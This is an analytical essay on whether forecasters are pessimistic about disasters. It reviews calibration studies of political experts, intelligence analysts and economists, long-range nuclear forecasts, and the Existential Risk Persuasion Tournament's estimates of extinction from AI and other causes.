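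The shadow also matters much less for disasters that usually leave survivors. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, almost every world that had fought one would still contain people who knew about it. Eighty years without a nuclear war would then be ordinary evidence about how often such wars begin, and the limit of 2.9% a year would apply to the wars themselves. Multiplying that limit by one in a thousand gives an annual extinction risk from nuclear war below about 1 in 35,000. If one such war in ten caused extinction, the limit on that risk would instead be about 1 in 350, and we can't use the absence of nuclear war since 1945 to determine which fraction is closer to the truth.

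## Calibration of forecasters on bad outcomes

Economists and intelligence analysts regularly forecast bad outcomes such as recessions and border wars, and researchers have scored thousands of these forecasts. If professional forecasters are generally too pessimistic, their records should show it.

Testing forecasters for pessimism or optimism requires scoring their forecasts of bad and good outcomes separately. Suppose that when an analyst gives bad outcomes a 30% chance, they happen 20% of the time. If good outcomes she gives a 30% chance happen 40% of the time, she is a pessimist. If they also happen only 20% of the time, she overestimates the chance of both good and bad outcomes, and someone who checked only her forecasts of bad outcomes would mistake this for pessimism.

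### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives each of forty independent disasters a 5% chance, and none of them happens. This is only weak evidence that she is an alarmist, because even if all her probabilities were right, she had a 13% chance of this result ($0.95^{40}\approx 0.13$). The chance would fall below 5%, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, only if she had made 59 such forecasts and none of the disasters had happened. If she had given the disasters smaller probabilities, it would take many more forecasts to check them.

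| Chance she gives each disaster | Non-events needed before luck is a poor excuse |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A record without events can also rule out high rates. The method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to humanity's survival gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ after $n$ independent trials without an event. For forty trials the bound is 7.5%, so her forty cases without an event don't show that 5% was too high, and the true rate could even be 7%.

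A short record can be enough to show that a forecaster badly understates risks, while someone who overstates small risks may go undetected for decades. For example, if a forecaster gives ten independent disasters a 1% chance each, the chance of two or more happening is only about 0.4% if he is right, so two disasters would be strong evidence against him.

These calculations also assume that the outcomes are independent. If forty forecasts all concern members of one alliance, a single decision may settle most of them, and the record then provides much less evidence than forty independent forecasts would.

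### Political experts and security officials

Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years testing how well experts foresee political and economic events, and published the results in 2005. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The topics ranged from economic growth to the stability of multi-ethnic states, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Most of the forecasts looked one to five years ahead.

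Experts found it hard to forecast better than people from other fields, or better than a simple rule that assumed events would keep happening as often as before. They were also overconfident. Tetlock's study is relevant to pessimism because its three outcomes usually included both a change for the better and a change for the worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) cites the study for the finding that foreign policy analysts overrate the chance of changes to the status quo. Analysts who expect too much change will predict too many collapses, but they may also predict too many recoveries.

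Friedman collected more than 60,000 probability judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only 2,546 of the judgements were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

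The officials were very overconfident. Statements they thought 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and statements they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. More than two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. They did about as badly as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better. About 85% of the outcomes they called 95% likely came true.

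Because of overconfidence, officials usually overstate a danger when they call it 90% likely and understate it when they call it 10% likely. We can't apply the point about low estimates to human extinction, because Friedman's questions were not about very rare events. If someone gives each of a hundred freak accidents a 10% chance, his estimates are almost certainly too high, however confident he is that the accidents won't happen.

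The officials also leaned towards "yes". Friedman asked half of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%, and they exceeded 100% for 244 of the questions. (Support theory and Costello and Watts's model of random memory errors both predict 100% for a pair like this, so neither explains the result.)

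On average, then, the officials added about five percentage points to the probability of whichever statement they read. This could easily look like pessimism in a survey that asks only about disasters, though the same people would look optimistic in a survey about ceasefires and peace treaties. Friedman suggests that the habit helps to exaggerate threats, but he also connects it with wars in which both sides expect to win. Researchers measuring pessimism could remove most of the effect by asking half of their subjects for the chance that the disaster will *not* happen.

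Some of this error is easy to correct. Friedman showed a randomly chosen group of officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 for officials who had not seen it, but still worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Friedman's officials answered thirty to forty questions in one sitting, and he treats their answers as a test of intuition. Analysts who write for ministers have more time to think. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian government unit that covers the Middle East and Africa. Fifteen analysts wrote the forecasts between 2005 and 2011, looking up to about a year ahead. One typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would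 decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

The analysts' forecasts were very accurate. If we count a forecast above 50% as a "yes" and any other as a "no", 94% were right, and the average Brier score was 0.074. The average stated probability was within one percentage point of how often the events happened, so the analysts had no general lean towards "yes".

The forecasters' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that the corrections that would have brought the forecasts closest to the observed frequencies moved most of the probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

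| Analysts' stated probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |

These analysts overestimated the probability of unlikely dangers, giving 25% when it should have been about 10%, and underestimated the probability of likely ones. A minister who read only about one kind of danger would have thought them alarmist or complacent, but could not have judged from that whether they were pessimists.

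Security professionals therefore made opposite errors in the two studies. Mandel and Barnes suspect that accountability made the Canadians cautious. Managers reviewed every forecast, and the analysts had to defend their work to sceptical readers. Experts in academic studies, by contrast, usually know their answers are anonymous. The Canadians were also more underconfident about questions that mattered more to policy, which fits this explanation.

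Easier questions could be another reason, since people tend to be underconfident about easy questions and overconfident about hard ones. But among the Canadian forecasts, underconfidence was greater on the harder questions, so ease alone can't explain it. The questions may still have been easier overall than Friedman's, because the analysts were writing about countries they knew and chose what to forecast. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, mostly because the wording was too vague to score. Counting those forecasts as partly right or wrong raised the average Brier score only to 0.090.

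Smaller studies that Friedman reviews had mixed results. The 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates were overconfident at first and improved over time. Another 99 forecasts by American analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

### Recessions that economists did not foresee

Bad outcomes are common enough in economics to count. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared growth forecasts with results in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They found 153 recessions, defined as years in which output fell, in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. The table shows the average private forecast at two dates.

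| | April of the year before | October of the year itself |
|---|---|---|
| Recessions foreseen | 5 | 118 |
| Recessions missed | 148 | 35 |
| False alarms | 8 | 33 |

In April of the year before a recession, forecasters expected growth of about 3% in the countries heading for one. Their forecasts were almost six percentage points too high on average. The International Monetary Fund did no better than private economists, missing 147 of the 153 recessions. VoxEU reports that economists also missed turning points in earlier periods, and that a more precise definition of recession makes no difference. The IMF's record looks even worse over a wider set of countries. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports an analyst's finding that by the spring of the year of a downturn, the IMF was predicting fewer than a quarter of downturns, whereas the proportion is just over half in An and colleagues' figures.

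These figures are weaker evidence of optimism among economists than they seem, because the forecasts are single figures for growth, not probabilities. Suppose that every country has a 12% chance of recession each year and nobody can tell which countries will have one. The best single guess for each country is then that it will grow. A forecaster who always predicts growth will miss all 153 recessions, even if she correctly believes that about one country in eight will have a recession each year.

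Judging forecasters only on years that turned out to be recessions also makes almost any of them look too optimistic. When An and colleagues examined booms instead, years when a country grew unusually fast, the same forecasters looked too pessimistic. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points below actual growth.

Economists' forecast revisions are better evidence of a fault. They lowered their forecasts in a series of small steps. If they had used each piece of news fully, one revision would not have helped predict the next. An and colleagues connect this with the economist William Nordhaus's view that forecasters are slow to absorb both good and bad news.

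The forecasts also show some signs of optimism. The average growth forecast across good and bad years started at about 3% for rich countries and 4.5% for emerging ones, then fell over the following two years, so the early forecasts were probably a little too high in general. By October of the year being forecast, though, missed recessions and false alarms were almost equally common.

An and colleagues consider two reasons why economists missed the recessions. Economists may lack the information to predict them, or they may lack the incentive, because wrongly predicting a recession could damage their reputation more than correctly predicting one would help it. An and colleagues think the missed booms support the first explanation, but this evidence does not seem decisive, since an economist who is afraid of standing out would avoid predicting booms too.

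Economists mostly expect too little change, while the experts in Tetlock's study expected too much. The economists issued only eight false alarms in 1,153 years without a recession, far fewer than we would expect if both groups were simply pessimists.

### Testing whether unequal costs explain a bias

Some forecasts are biased on purpose. A hospital manager who expects to need 50 beds but forecasts 90 is choosing a high quantile of demand, because having too few beds does more harm than having too many. Economists have tried to distinguish this deliberate bias from error.

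Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2008) argue in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that the usual tests can't show whether biased forecasts are irrational. Researchers using these tests assume that errors in either direction are equally bad, so when they find bias, they conclude that the forecasters are irrational. But a rational forecaster can also make biased forecasts if errors in one direction are even slightly worse. Elliott and colleagues instead test whether the forecaster could be rational under any of a family of loss functions, which describe how bad each error is.

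The method is easiest to follow when the harm from an error is proportional to its size. Suppose a finance ministry forecasts growth for forty quarters, and growth turns out lower than forecast in only ten. If forecasting too much growth were as harmful as forecasting too little, we would expect about twenty, so the forecasts look too pessimistic. But the ministry may be aiming for the 25% quantile of growth, which is the right choice if forecasting too much growth is three times as harmful as forecasting too little by the same amount. The ministry might, for example, fear that forecasting too much would force it to cut budgets in the middle of the year.

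So far, almost any bias could be excused by choosing suitable costs. The real test is whether the same costs explain the forecasts under all conditions. If $y$ is actual growth, $f$ is the forecast, and $\alpha$ is the quantile that the costs imply, a rational forecaster's errors must satisfy

$$E\big[(\mathbf{1}\{y<f\}-\alpha)\,z\big]=0$$

for every piece of information $z$ that she had when she made the forecast. (The term $\mathbf{1}\{y<f\}$ is 1 when growth falls short of the forecast and 0 otherwise.) In words, growth should fall short a quarter of the time whatever she knew beforehand.

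Suppose that unemployment had been rising before twenty of the forty forecasts. If growth fell short of the forecast in five of those twenty quarters and in five of the others, a good explanation is that the ministry treated one kind of error as worse than the other. If growth fell short in nine of those twenty and in only one of the others, no fixed weighting of the two errors can explain the pattern. In that case, the ministry was ignoring useful information in the unemployment figures, and its forecasts were too hopeful when unemployment had been rising and too gloomy when it had not.

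In earlier work on IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann rarely found irrationality once they allowed for errors in one direction being worse for the forecaster than errors in the other. This is a reason to hesitate before calling an official forecast psychologically biased. But it doesn't show that the officials really faced such unequal consequences, because the method infers from the forecasts what consequences would make them rational, as the three economists explain in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*.

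The test requires researchers to choose a family of loss functions and to pick information that the forecaster really had. The simple version also assumes that her loss function stayed the same. *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Wang and Lee, 2014) dropped this last assumption and applied the test to successive periods of American growth and inflation forecasts, including those of the Federal Reserve's staff. Both the size and the direction of the estimated asymmetry changed over time. The Federal Reserve may fear high inflation in one decade and recession in another. But if the estimated asymmetry can change direction from period to period, it can also account for ordinary mistakes, which makes asymmetric loss harder to refute as an explanation.

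Independent evidence about the consequences of forecast errors would make the test stronger. If a ministry's rules force it to cut spending whenever growth falls short of its forecast, we can predict, before looking at its record, that its growth forecasts will be too low.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Nearly all these forecasts looked no more than five years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the research on long-range forecasting and found little good data. He later pressed Tetlock to publish one of the few exceptions, a set of forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 and could not finish scoring until 2022.

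*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of about 6,500 forecasts made by 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged forty possible secessions and border changes. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects and left out countries like Iceland, whose future would have been too easy to predict.

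The table shows the average forecast minus the observed frequency, in percentage points. A positive number means the forecasters overestimated the chance of change.

| Horizon | New nuclear powers | Border changes and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +2 | −3 |
| 10 years | 0 | −1 |
| 25 years | +6 | −3 |

Over 25 years, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and slightly underestimated border changes. The first error looks like pessimism, and the second looks like complacency if we count border changes as bad, though some secessions are peaceful and welcome.

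Both errors are small enough to be luck. For nuclear weapons, the average 25-year forecast was about 17%, which implies about seven changes among the 42 cases (21 from each year). There were five, because Pakistan and North Korea count in both years and India in one. The paper notes that Iran could fairly plausibly have become a nuclear power too. If Iran had tested a weapon by 2013, there would have been seven changes and no overestimate. For borders, the forecasts implied about eight changes and there were nine. The paper's narrow margins of error for its averages seem to reflect differences between forecasters, and can't account for everyone forecasting the same few events.

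Specialists on nuclear weapons overestimated proliferation a little less than other forecasters did, and they were better at telling which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. When specialists gave a country a better than even chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate dangers more than others, since stressing a danger makes their expertise more valuable. Specialists on borders were no more accurate than anyone else.

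The forecasts were clearly informative over the longer period, even though accuracy declined. The specialists had given an average chance of 72% to countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to countries that did not. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. But the researchers had deliberately picked subjects on which foresight seemed possible, so we shouldn't expect forecasters to do as well on new technologies or on wars that nobody is worried about yet.

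Many of the forecasters also failed to account for how risk accumulates over time. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an event in five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it a 41% chance over 25 years. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave longer-term forecasts that were lower than this calculation implies. This mistake leads forecasters to underestimate distant dangers, but it can also offset an initial estimate that was too high.

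The response scale was also too coarse to record small risks. It had steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told people to round a chance to zero if it seemed closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of answers were zero. Someone who thought each of twenty countries had a 4% chance of an event would have expected 0.8 events in total, but their recorded answers would have added up to zero. The rounding may therefore have hidden some pessimism about unlikely dangers, and the study provides almost no evidence about whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk.

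In 1997 the forecasters also judged the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Specialists on nuclear weapons | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists have better scores. But this outcome had an 89% chance on the specialists' figures and an 82% chance on the others', so it favours the specialists by a factor of less than 1.1. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse scores. People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile put the risk much higher than people who thought it was robust, and 25 years without nuclear use is only weak evidence about which group is right.

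### Incentives and the direction of error

These records don't show a general pessimism. Economists miss far more recessions than they falsely predict. Specialists on nuclear weapons were less alarmed than other forecasters, though in a later tournament on human extinction, specialists were more alarmed. Where professionals lean in one direction, the penalties they face seem a more promising explanation than temperament. An analyst who must defend every figure to a manager has a reason to avoid extreme ones, and an economist has a reason not to be the only one predicting a recession. This is still mostly conjecture, because nobody in these studies changed the penalties to see whether the forecasts changed.

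Feedback probably matters too. Mandel and Barnes mention meteorologists and bridge players as very well calibrated experts, and people in both fields find out within hours or days whether they were right. Even a meteorologist could have a motive to exaggerate, if viewers blamed him for a ruined picnic but not for an umbrella they didn't need. Suppose he announced a 20% chance of rain whenever he believed it was 5%. After 300 such days, his forecasts would have implied 60 wet days, but only about 15 would have occurred, and anyone who kept count would notice. A forecaster of nuclear war could exaggerate as much for her whole career without being caught.

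Forecasters in the larger studies may also have been pessimistic in ways the studies were not designed to detect. The Canadian analysts' average forecast was almost exactly right, but that average combines good and bad outcomes. If the analysts had overstated the probability of every bad outcome by five percentage points and understated the probability of an equal number of good ones by the same amount, the average would have been just as accurate. Researchers could check for this by marking the outcome in each of the 1,514 forecasts as good or bad for Canada.

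## Forecasts of human extinction and what short-term accuracy says about them

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely humanity is to be extinct by 2100. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in short-term forecasting tournaments. Both groups also made forecasts about the next few years, and we can now check some of those.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

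The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of them specialists in artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. Participants first gave their forecasts privately, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and finally every team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage.

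Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash, according to the economist Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers also rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, because waiting until 2100 to award prizes was impractical.

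The table combines medians from the interview and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come only from specialists in each of those risks.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
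| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The superforecasters' figures for AI, nuclear war and natural causes add up to less than half of their 1% total. This isn't necessarily a mistake. If three people each assign a 1% chance to a different danger and zero to the other two, each person's total is 1%, but the median for each danger is zero.

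Both groups put natural extinction at about 1 in 25,000, which is within the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from two million years of survival. So the experts did not rate every danger higher than the superforecasters did, and they were willing to give very low estimates. The groups agreed on natural extinction, where they had a long record to consult, but their estimates of extinction from AI and nuclear war, where they had no such record, differed by a factor of seven or eight.

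People who gave a high probability for one man-made danger also tended to give high probabilities for the others. This could come from a general belief about how fragile civilisation is, which might be right or wrong, or from a gloomy temperament.

The participants were not a random sample of either group. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts declined to take part because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him they declined because they thought the experts were wrong. We therefore can't tell whether selection made either group's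 median too high or too low.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. The largest change that Karger mentions in his interview was in forecasts of extinction from AI. The AI experts' forecast fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger hesitates to attribute even this change to persuasion, because news about AI safety may have reassured the experts at the time.

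Karger and colleagues argue that so little movement would be puzzling if people were weighing evidence impartially. They think it is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

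However, we would also expect the first finding if the danger lies in the future. Suppose two forecasters agree that no AI system will be able to threaten humanity before 2040. One thinks the risk of extinction will be 0.2% a year from then on, and the other thinks it will be 0.01%.

| Chance of extinction from AI by | Worried forecaster | Unworried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0% | 0% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.1% |
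| 2100 | 11% | 0.6% |

The two forecasters give identical answers for 2030 and very different ones for 2100, though neither is less careful about the later date. A long-range forecast that looks extreme beside a moderate short-range one is therefore weak evidence of bias.

The second finding is better evidence, because the organisers knew what the other participants had forecast and so could see the mistake. But the mistake was about other people's opinions, and someone can wrongly suppose that his colleagues share his fears and still be right about the danger. If a search for confirming evidence explains why the experts changed their forecasts so little, it presumably also explains why the superforecasters did.

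The discussions may also have been too poor to change anyone's mind. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and a superforecaster who asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion. Former participants, commenting on the announcement, complained of hastily written notes, teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and waits of more than a week for a reply.

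The institute tested this explanation in a later project with 22 people chosen from the two extremes of the argument. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, the participants disagreed almost as much as before, although Karger judged that they largely understood one another's arguments.

The two groups agreed surprisingly closely on some questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important fields. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, or would at least halve the population and greatly reduce people's wellbeing. The sceptics saw a 30% chance. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about when the danger will come.

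The two groups' forecasts also imply different changes in risk over time. If a 25% risk by 2100 continued at the same rate, it would reach about 98% over a thousand years, so the worried group must expect what Thorstad calls a time of perils, followed by much safer centuries. A 0.1% risk by 2100 would reach only 1.3%, so the sceptics must expect the danger to grow later, unless most of their 30% consists of disasters short of extinction. Sceptics who expect later danger still take the risk from AI seriously, and if they are right, there is more time to prepare.

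### The questions that now have answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the forecasts. On questions in their own fields, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

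AI progress surprised forecasters the most. Three of the questions in the table are about standard tests of how well AI systems solve mathematics problems (MATH), answer exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and understand long texts (QuALITY). The fourth asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI did so in July 2025.

| Outcome that occurred | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
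|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models raised all four scores together, so the four forecasting failures are not independent. But both groups clearly expected slower progress, and the superforecasters missed by more.

Both groups made the opposite mistake with green technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

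In all six cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about energy. Neither result alone is enough to show that experts understand technology better or that enthusiasm misleads them. Tetlock's earlier work also suggested that experts overestimate the chance of change, a habit that happened to help them on the AI questions.

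Individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so the rules were hard to beat. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, but it did not beat the trend rule.

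Applied to extinction, the no-change rule would have been right in every year of human history, and it would fail only in the year extinction occurred. Its success therefore gives sceptics little reason to ignore forecasts of extinction.

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. Accuracy could still be relevant to judging forecasts of extinction. The researchers found few differences between the short-run forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI and those of the third least worried, so the two groups would get similar scores whichever is right about 2100.

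The result still removes one common reason for preferring the lower figures, that superforecasters have the better record. They have a good record on elections and foreign affairs, but on these questions they were no more accurate than the experts. But we can't infer that the low figures are wrong. One reader of the announcement noted that several forecasters who did especially well in a 2023 competition were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster, though he acknowledged that these were a handful of cases he had happened to notice.

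### Progress and danger

It is tempting to argue that anyone who underestimated AI progress must also have underestimated the danger. If $A$ means that very capable AI exists by 2100 and $E$ means that it causes extinction by then, then

$$P(E)=P(A)\,P(E\mid A)$$

The benchmark results bear mainly on $P(A)$. The sceptics in the later project already gave such systems a 90% chance of arriving and put the risk at 0.1%. If they became certain that the systems would arrive, and changed nothing else, their estimate of the risk would rise only to 0.11%.

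If advanced AI arrived earlier, there would also be more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. In the tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060 and experts in 2046. If the risk per year stayed the same, 54 years of exposure instead of 40 would raise the total risk by about a third, which is far too little to explain an eightfold difference.

The better argument is that fast progress in AI would make each year more dangerous, because researchers and governments would have less time to learn how to control the systems. This may well be true, but scores on mathematics tests can't establish it. We would need evidence about how quickly safety measures improve compared with the systems themselves. Similarly, disappointing progress in carbon capture doesn't by itself show how many people climate change will kill.

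### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public about extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for any cause and 2% for AI, between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. The researchers then asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of unlikely events and their known probabilities, such as the roughly one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Both medians fell by a factor of more than half a million, to one in 15 million for any cause and one in 30 million for AI.

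The new version of the question seems to have changed two things. It gave people examples to compare, and it asked for odds ("one in so many") instead of a percentage. Readers of the announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought that people associate percentages with everyday uncertainties such as elections, and odds with lotteries, so a person who means "possible but very unlikely" might write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds.

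A later survey supports the idea that many answers were not really estimates. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. These people may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list.

The second set of answers is probably too low. If a one in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 continued at the same rate, humanity would last more than a billion years on average, whereas the typical human-like species in the fossil record lasted 620,000 years. The estimate is also 600 times lower than the figure that experts and superforecasters agreed on for natural causes alone. So adding examples may have replaced one bad guess with another rather than corrected an exaggeration.

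A comparison can help, however. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000. One case proves very little, but researchers can repeat the exercise with many dangers whose frequency they know to see which way of asking produces the most accurate answers.

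It isn't yet known whether the format distorts experts' answers as badly. An employee of the institute suggested that the effect would be smaller, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect would be enormous. If changing the format lowered the superforecasters' 1% by a factor of only a thousand, it would become one in 100,000. When Karger gave his interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure of 0.004% for natural extinction is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that they were willing to go below 1%. But they had asteroid records to guide that estimate, and the format might influence them more when they have nothing else to go on.

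### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should disregard such estimates. They argue that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the figure seriously without asking for evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability should be able to justify that probability to them.

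Narayanan and Kapoor see no set of cases that could justify a probability of extinction from AI in the way that accidents among similar drivers justify an insurer's estimate. The disappearance of animal species and the Industrial Revolution provide little evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts by combining records of small ones with physics, but nobody has a theory of technology and government that would allow a similar estimate for AI.

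Forecasters are left to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the explanations for these figures and found much the same speculation as other people offer, such as that machines might persuade their operators to give up control, or might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

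They also argue that a good track record doesn't make the estimates reliable, because a forecaster who habitually exaggerates tiny risks could still have one. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster is better using the logarithmic score, another standard measure of accuracy, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

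This overstates the difficulty, because total scores are a poor way to look for that fault. The fault affects only about one event in a hundred, and total scores mix those events with all the rest. If we examined only the second forecaster's 1% forecasts, we would find that about half as many events happened as he predicted, and a couple of thousand such forecasts would usually be enough to reveal his exaggeration. That is still a lot of forecasts, and success with ordinary rare events might not carry over to AI.

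Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score may also push estimates up, because it sets no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens. They infer that a forecaster who is unsure between several figures should report one near the top of the range.

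This last argument is weaker than the others. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million. Her best report under the logarithmic score is the average, about 1%, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote. That figure is not inflated, and she should also use it to decide whether a precaution is worth taking, because she thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is 2%.

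If they are right about how unreliable the numbers are, the policy consequences are less clear than they suggest. They say restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One of their readers asks how they can be confident of this when nobody can estimate the risk. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asks whether we should also want policies that would help if it were high.

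Their answer to people who worry that the estimates may be too *low* is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict others' freedom. This is a reasonable and widely accepted political principle, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk. Someone who thinks that failing to prevent a catastrophe is much worse than imposing a needless restriction may also disagree about who bears the burden.

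Another reader raises a problem that better forecasting would not solve. A government needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, but it can't tell from a single probability of extinction what precautions the forecaster assumed. We can estimate the risk from asteroids on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no obvious equivalent to that baseline, because companies already work to make their products controllable. Schubert's distinction between a warning and a prediction applies here. A forecaster might give 1% because she expects strong regulation, so it would be a mistake to cite her figure as a reason not to regulate.

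Karger defends the numbers on more modest grounds. People who argue about regulation already assume that the risk is either large enough to matter or too small, and he thinks the argument goes better when they state that assumption. He mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said that she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Without the number, her listeners would have thought she was hardly worried. The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite it as evidence that people can't use such numbers sensibly.

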